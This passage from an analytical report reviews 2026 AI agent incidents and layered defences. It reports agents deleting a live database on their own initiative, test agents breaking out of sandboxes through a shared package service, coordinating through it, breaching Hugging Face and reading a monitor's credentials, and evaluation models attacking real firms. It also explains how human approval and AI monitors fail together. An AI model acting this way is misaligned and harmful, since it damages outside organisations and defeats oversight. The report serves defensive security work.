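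Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May and disabled the assistant the same day. It also cancelled the attackers' unused reset links. The attacks had begun 44 days earlier, on 17 April, and affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). That total is presumably an upper bound, as Meta said its Nebraska count was, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. The stolen accounts included a dormant one from Barack Obama's White House. The intruders could have read private messages, though Meta did not know whether they had seen any personal information.

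The attackers took about 460 accounts a day on average. If the rate was steady, Meta would have limited the total to about 3,200 by noticing within a week. Early detection would have saved even more if the attacks became more frequent as word spread.

Meta maintains that the assistant worked properly, and the fault was indeed in ordinary code. But nothing else in the process reliably connected the request to the account's owner, so the email check was a single point of failure for every account without two-factor authentication.

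### A coding agent deletes a database

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. Railway hosted PocketOS's systems, and the agent found a Railway token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, including the live database.

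The cause was the agent's unwanted initiative. Nobody had deceived it or told it to delete anything. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

Railway had several layers that could have prevented the loss:

- It offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required.
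- Its website delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. The connection for other software, which the agent used, deleted data immediately.
- PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to its founder, Jeremy Crane, whom TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes at length. One request removed both.

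The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS presumably noticed almost at once, because its service depended on the database, but by then an alarm would have been useless.

The agent could not reach the disaster backups that Railway keeps at another site in case it loses a data centre, and Railway later restored all the data. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage. PocketOS had also started to rebuild its records by hand.

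Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, and Railway's repairs support his view. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from software. The delay gives the customer time to recover whether the request comes from a thief, a mistaken employee or an overconfident agent. Railway also recommends its own tools for agents, which restrict an agent to a fixed list of operations. An agent can still misuse an operation on the list, so Abdelwahab's claim that the tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

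### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several unreleased or newly developed models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and deliberately left out some of the safeguards that its products have.

The agents still needed to install software. They did this through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, so the isolation of many sandboxes depended on this one shared service. Many of the agents also used the same credential for it.

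The agents wanted answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents looked for solutions elsewhere, and several reasoned that Hugging Face might have them. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the test's automatic grader would require more. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

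Several layers of defence failed in turn. OpenAI's network controls blocked at least one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they used Artifactory as a message board, which made one agent's discovery available to the rest. The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. They used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and gained full control of at least one.

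Hugging Face's layers were not independent either. The agents obtained credentials from its servers for its cloud accounts, messaging platform, code repositories and private network. They used the private network credentials to get past a boundary that protected the code. According to OpenAI, they went from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

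Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with connecting separate warning signs. The main intrusion happened over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and Hugging Face noticed it within about four days. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

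The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own computers. A company that plans to investigate an incident with a supplier's AI should check beforehand that the supplier will allow it.

OpenAI took much longer to act, although its staff and monitoring tools had picked up signs of trouble weeks earlier.

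| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how important this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
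| 4–5 July | Artifactory stopped working, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

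The first known unintended internet access through Artifactory was on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The most serious failure was probably on 27 June, when the detection layer raised an alert but the people who received it let the test continue. The first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though their importance is much easier to see in hindsight.

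OpenAI's July repairs also left the main dependence in place, because every sandbox still had to trust Artifactory, the shared service. The repairs fixed one flaw in it, but by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents had reached the internet through another. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment.

The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These included credentials for the sensors of the security monitoring tool that was supposed to detect the agents. The tool still raised the alarm that day.

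At Hugging Face, the agents obtained limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. In late July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into a total of four accounts, each on a different service (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents used one account's storage to hold stolen credentials and other files.

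Much of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the public judges it. But its evidence matches Hugging Face's on an important point. Hugging Face had already replaced, during its own response, two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All four took place in security exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to break into an invented company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

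Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
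|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the invented target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records. | It recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and then a security company's database | It kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
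| An internal research model | One company's application, after it scanned about 9,000 targets | It stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems, after it was unable to abandon its task | Anthropic had studied this case in less depth by September |

The open connection was enough to put real organisations at risk because the tests had few other safeguards. The instructions set no limits on where the models could look, nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to intervene. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its tests had depended mostly on one safeguard, which was setting up the environment correctly. Some of the victims also had weak security, such as easily guessed passwords.

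The safeguards that finally worked either belonged to other organisations or were unreliable. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, and PyPI had quarantined the LiteLLM packages in March. The research model stopped on its own, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic ran it again from various points in the record, it continued the attack in most cases. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and never stopped on the grounds that the company was real.

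Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest of them. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. Its first search, of 141,006 test runs, had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Two of the first three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings.

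In July, Anthropic judged that the most serious harm in the first three cases was Opus 4.7's access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 also stole credentials from a security company that it had not set out to attack. The company's scanner was one of the 15 systems that installed the package.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that its surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and tended to misread evidence in ways that let them continue. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Correcting the configuration would probably have prevented all four incidents, but it would not have changed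 these tendencies in the models.

### What carries over from tests to ordinary use

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in tests where the companies had told the models to attack computers and had switched off the filters their products use to block hacking. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can let them. The incidents therefore do not show how likely an AI office assistant is to break into another company's systems.

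The companies' later experiments suggest that their product safeguards would have helped a lot:

- With the instructions and software of its coding product, OpenAI's models tried to compromise infrastructure less than 1% as often as in the original kind of test.
- A second OpenAI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI checked.
- The filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents that it studied in depth.

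These results are encouraging, but they come from the companies themselves, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary. A safeguard that catches a known incident may also miss the next one. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack even in hindsight, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. The agent and its monitor would then have failed for the same reason.

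The weaknesses in the other layers apply more directly to other organisations. Any company can have a credential that many programs share, a connection that somebody wrongly believes is closed, or an alert that a tired employee dismisses. The agents also got through the defences of Hugging Face's servers, which were a real company's production systems and not part of a test.

Agents also look for ways around obstacles in ordinary work. OpenAI found that one of its models increasingly probed its surroundings during training when the expected tools or internet access were missing. Similarly, temporary errors in the simulated office tasks led models to choose more powerful tools. PocketOS lost its database during routine programming, not during an attack exercise.

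### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Officials cited in Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) said it was doing health research. An agent can therefore enter restricted parts of a system without being told to attack computers.

*Australia condemns OpenAI after AI breach in health portal* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an AI agent circumvented a health portal's security protocols to reach confidential files. The agent began with the same access as everyone else, because the portal lets anyone download health statistics anonymously. The separation between these public files and the non-public ones failed.

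OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about how far OpenAI's model got. OpenAI said the model saw aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side had evidence that the model reached patients' records, so whatever separates those records from the statistics seems to have worked.

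OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the access. That period includes the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell the government, and only the first is a failure of detection. The delay mattered because the government could not search for further damage until it knew. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may have been compromised. The government may also have been slow to act. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

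Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Kitson. The known harm seems small because aggregate statistics are not very sensitive, but the same failure on a portal that held personal records could have been serious.

### The disputed intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in a demonstration that Anthropic disputes. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) gives both accounts. The agents worked for the intruder and did not start with access granted by Anthropic.

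Cathedral said that its agents took less than 12 hours to get in through third-party software, and that they reached salary records and internal messages. As in the theft of Drift tokens, another company's software provided a way around the victim's own defences. The 12-hour figure does not measure how long Anthropic took to notice.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents did not reach its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code or conversations, which suggests that a further layer of defence worked. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

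Cathedral, as a security startup, benefits from a dramatic finding, while Anthropic, as the affected company, benefits from a modest one. Their accounts are still largely compatible, since Cathedral emphasises what its agents reached and Anthropic emphasises what they did not reach. The agents evidently got past at least one layer of defence, but it is less clear how many others they faced.

### One failure or several?

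When a system already has several weaknesses, one more failure can be enough to cause harm. PocketOS's broad token, the missing delay and the backups beside the live data were all there before the agent started work, so the agent needed to make only one bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, a single wrong setting gave the models access to the internet, although they still had to get past the victims' defences.

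OpenAI's agents got past several layers of defence over a period of weeks, and employees had more than one chance to stop them. But the layers were not independent, because the agents used the same package service to reach the internet and to share what they had found.

| One failure or several? | Incident | What failed | What held or ended it | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Meta's support assistant | The check on the email address | Two-factor authentication on some accounts, then Meta's decision to disable the assistant | 44 days |
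| One | PocketOS | The agent's judgement, with no delay to limit the damage | A copy of the data outside the agent's reach | Probably almost immediate |
| One, to reach the internet | Anthropic's four incidents | The setting that should have closed the connection | PyPI in one case and the model itself in another | About three months for the earliest of the first three, and seven for the fourth |
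| Several in turn | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The package service, the separation of agents and the response to alerts, then Hugging Face's credentials and network boundary | Hugging Face's response, then OpenAI's decision to stop the tests | About four days at most for Hugging Face, and 54 days for OpenAI to act |
| Not established | Medicare portal | The separation of public and non-public files | Apparently the separation of patients' records | No more than 84 days |
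| Not established | Cathedral and Anthropic | Protection around third-party software | By Anthropic's account, the separation of model weights and source code | Not established |

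## Do human approval and a second AI add independent layers?

An organisation that doesn't trust an agent to act alone can have a person approve its actions or a second AI model review them. Both checks stop some harmful actions, but they add less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, because people approve many requests they should refuse and AI models often make the same mistakes as each other.

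### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

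Neither figure proves that users are careless. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a good reviewer should approve. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything without reading it. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

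A careful user may also lack the information needed to judge a request. For example, a request to run a script looks the same whether the script tidies a folder or empties it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

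A better measure is how many dangerous requests people refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. When Anthropic gave the commands to auto mode, an AI check that reviews actions in place of the user, auto mode blocked 89%.

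The published totals also show how far the two layers overlap:

| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a refusal by either layer had been enough to block a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI check alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the AI check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The layers were therefore not independent, probably because some commands looked harmless to both. Human review was also weak in this experiment. Even if the layers had been independent, it would have caught only about 16 of the 116 commands that the AI check missed.

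Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad approval, although they knew someone was evaluating them. In an earlier test, the AI check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

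### Approval, automatic decisions or rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

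One group approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approval at each step | Automatic decisions | Self-written rules |
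|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The self-written rules protected least because most of them sent the decision back to participants during the day. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 245 unrequested actions in this group, the rules blocked 31 and allowed 15. Participants decided on the other 199 and approved 133 of them. Participants therefore personally approved nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

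"Ask" was often a reasonable choice. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted as well as the lounge pass. A "never" rule for accessing private information would have blocked only unrequested actions, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They could not know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

The reason this group approved more actions when asked is less clear. People who objected to an action may have chosen "never", so that the approval requests went to more willing participants. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even when the actions decided by rules are included, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that approved every step. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not test this.

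In the automatic group, the AI model flagged ten actions for participants to review, including all seven unrequested ones, but participants approved nearly half of those seven. Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, along with three that the user needed.

Some approvals were probably sensible. In the group that approved each step, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61% but doesn't change their order. The study was also a scripted exercise of about 11 minutes with no real money at stake. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between self-written rules and approval at each step remained statistically significant, but the difference from automatic decisions did not.

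Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. A company that asks employees whether they feel in control of an agent may therefore learn little about how well they protect the company.

A human reviewer may also depend on the agent for information. Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler asks an accounts clerk to approve each refund. If a stranger's email has already led the assistant to change the customer's bank details, a clerk who checks the payment against the customer's record will find that they match. Ghanem (2026) makes a similar point about judgement in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*: someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming their own view is no longer independent of the machine.

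### Twenty-seven programs, then forty-eight

A second AI model does not get tired after 50 requests, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

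In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities work without communicating, each writing a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran every program on a million random inputs and found that the programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

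*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. It used the original specification with 69 combinations of agent, model and language, drawn from five coding agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test as in 1986, and each of these then ran on a million inputs.

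Of the 48 programs the agents wrote, 27 never failed. But there were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different languages did not prevent these shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

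Most of the failures came from two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. The agents had independently chosen the same plausible but incorrect method, so a second program using that method would have confirmed the first one's answer.

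Some of the other failures came from the specification, which had an ambiguous condition about angles. Adding more programmers or models cannot reliably fix such a problem, since they all start from the same text. Similarly, if the wholesaler's refund policy is wrong, a second reviewer who follows it will approve the same wrong refunds.

Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Some of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173.

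The gain was also far smaller than independence would have allowed. The 115 predicted shared failures are spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, and each group of three contains three pairs. An average group should therefore have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs:

115 × 3 / 1,128 = 0.31

Voting cut failures to about a third, but voting among independent programs would have cut them to less than a thousandth. The count of 429 shared failures does not show this difference, because it counts an input once even if many programs fail on it.

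A broader test produced a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain.

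### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Companies train their models separately, but they often use much of the same public text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means that one model's errors give no information about the other's and 1 means that they err on the same questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

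9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

A hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.5 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%), while independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel.

Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that, on a mixture of tasks, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. In a larger comparison, 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, although the answer key may be wrong for a few of them.

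Even a larger drop in correlation may do little to reduce the errors that matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two reviewers both accept the same false claim from their error rates, p1 and p2, and the correlation r between their errors:

Both accept = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues measured within a model family, both accept 4.2%. Choosing a reviewer from another family, where the average correlation was 0.26, reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving both error rates to 5% reduces it to 2.0%. A more accurate reviewer from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less similar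 one.

The measured benefit was even smaller. When the two models came from different families, both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. Under another method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). The study covered only 15 models with downloadable weights, so the best commercial models may behave differently.

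Models that get the same question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In a test on Colombian law, their wrong answers matched 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A company that treats agreement between two models as confirmation will miss the errors they share.

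People also share errors, but apparently less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, versus a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are now old, and forecasting is very different from checking a refund. The comparison still suggests that a second person may add more independence than a second model, if the person actually checks the work.

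### When the second model reviews the first

Finding errors in someone else's work differs somewhat from answering the same question. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7%.

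The improvement may come from the second model's ability rather than its difference from the first. Two reviews by the other company's leading model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and a cheaper model from a third company was no better than the original model at reviewing its work. The study was also small and conducted by one researcher. It is stronger evidence for using a capable second reviewer than for changing supplier for its own sake.

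A second reviewer with permission to change the work can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by OpenAI's Codex, fixed 26 that had failed and broke five that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. A reviewer that can only block an action cannot introduce errors like these, although it can delay useful work.

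These studies mostly concern ordinary mistakes. Someone trying to deceive an agent can look for text that also misleads the second AI, and in the prompt injection competition, attacks that worked on one company's model often worked on others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which assumes the agent itself may be compromised, found that AI reviewers tend to miss the same actions, while a fixed-rule check has less overlap with them in what it misses.

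### Do safety techniques share failure modes?

The same question applies to the techniques developers use to make AI models themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven of these techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique may not work.

Some failure modes could affect many safety techniques at once. Safety measures can make a model less useful or more expensive, so a developer under commercial pressure may leave out several of them. A sudden jump in capability could also defeat several techniques that worked on weaker models. The paper tentatively concludes that the techniques share many failure modes, but it also finds notable differences between them. Its analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes but does not measure how often they occur.

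Layers that are partly dependent still help. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant accepts 1 in 20 false refund requests. The company adds an AI reviewer that normally misses 1 in 20, but misses half of those the assistant has accepted, because the same requests fool both. If the company assumed the two were independent, it would expect 1 false request in 400 to get through. The actual rate would be 1 in 40, which is ten times the expected rate but half the rate with no reviewer.

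Shared failures matter more for choosing the second layer than for deciding whether to have one. Suppose the company instead used a cruder check that misses 30% of false refunds, whether or not the assistant has accepted them. Only 1.5% of false refunds would then get past both layers, compared with 2.5% with the AI reviewer. The cruder check would miss six times as many false refunds as the AI reviewer if each were tested alone, but it adds more protection to the assistant because its failures are unrelated to the assistant's.

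The result also depends on how the company combines the reviewers' decisions. The panels that did worse than their best member decided by majority vote, which lets several models with the same misconception outvote one that is right. If any reviewer can block a refund, adding a reviewer cannot let more false refunds through unless it makes the others less careful. But the company will also block more genuine refunds.

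Organisational separation is a poor guide to whether two reviewers are independent. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, requires reviewers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies could meet all three requirements while using the same AI model, and even models from different suppliers may have learned from much of the same public text. In Ghanem's view, independence is a property of a particular pair of reviewer and agent, so a reviewer may be independent of one agent but share the blind spots of another.

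## Which designs restore separate layers, and what do they cost?

A security layer is separate from an AI agent only if it still works when someone deceives the agent or the agent makes a mistake. Several designs try to achieve this by having ordinary software or a person, instead of the language model, make decisions about keys, payments or deletions. Each design removes some common causes of failure but leaves others, and each makes the agent slower, less useful or harder to maintain.

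The kitchen equipment wholesaler is a hard case for all of these designs. To do ordinary refund work, its assistant has to read email from strangers, look up private customer records and pay refunds, and this combination of access makes it dangerous. The main test is how each design handles the false refund email with new bank details.

### Keeping the keys away from the agent

The agent holds permanent credentials for email, files, customer records and payments. A thief who copies them can use them until somebody revokes them, which took twelve days in the Drift case. A credential broker stores the permanent credentials instead and gives the agent a temporary token for each task.

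Hartman has designed a broker with two parts. At the wholesaler it would work like this:

1. The assistant proves its identity to the broker and describes what it needs, such as read access to a customer's record.
2. The deciding part checks the request against the company's rules. It has no access to any keys.
3. If it approves, it signs the approval and sends it to the issuing part, which creates the token but cannot approve anything itself.
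4. The token works only for the assistant and expires within seconds or minutes.

An intruder who takes over the part that makes decisions gets no keys. The protection is weaker against an intruder who fully controls the part that holds the keys, because they may not need an approval. The broker also plants fake credentials that no properly working agent would use. If an agent tries one, the broker revokes all the agent's access and alerts the security team.

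In Hartman's example, an agent has a token that can only read performance data and lasts 60 seconds. An attacker who deceives the agent at that moment gets only that token, because the credentials for the other systems do not exist yet. This is too optimistic, since a deceived agent can ask the broker for the next token under its genuine identity. After reading the false refund email, the wholesaler's assistant would request permission to change a customer's record and then to pay a refund, both of which are normal requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the company has authorised.

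A broker therefore removes stolen long-lived credentials as a common cause of failure, but deception remains one. Hartman proposes that the broker approve low-risk requests automatically, send moderate-risk ones to a person for approval, and also require a second proof of the approver's identity for the most dangerous ones. If the wholesaler put refunds in the middle group and a clerk took half an hour to respond, every refund would take at least half an hour. The company also has to write rules for each tool, and the assistant stops working if the broker fails.

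### Keeping a stranger's text out of the plan

The CaMeL design separates planning from reading by using two language models, as Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. One model receives only the user's request and selects which tools to use and in what order. The other reads outside text and extracts information from it, but cannot change the plan. The plan is a short program, and the software that runs it tracks where each value came from.

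Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to refund the order mentioned in this morning's email. The plan is to extract the order number, look up the order and pay the amount to the account on the customer's record. If the email also contains an instruction to change the bank details, the instruction has no effect because the plan has no such step. The software records that the order number came from a stranger's email and the account number from the database, so the company can allow payments only to account numbers from the database.

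A stranger can still supply a false value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked it to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL followed the correct plan, but text in the message led it to use an attacker's ID. A rule against taking IDs from messages would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the owner's request. The wholesaler has the same problem when a real customer emails new bank details.

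CaMeL also needs a trusted request to plan from. The wholesaler's assistant works through the support mailbox by itself, so the only request is often the stranger's email. The company would have to write plans in advance for common requests, such as refunds and delivery questions, and send the rest to a clerk.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a reported software problem, finds that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarise both. An agent with a fixed plan cannot adapt like this, and it does somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

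Tracking where values come from is also hard once a language model has combined them. Nobody can tell which inputs influenced which part of the output, so it is safest to assume that every input's restrictions apply to all of it. A summary of ten emails and a customer record would count as both untrusted and private. After a few such steps, almost all data would count as both, and a strict rule would block almost every action. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem.

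### Avoiding the dangerous combination

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, meaning the time an agent keeps the same context, it should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision. The last property includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the rule covers false refunds and deleted records as well as stolen data.

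The wholesaler could remove any one of the three:

| What the company removes | What the assistant can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
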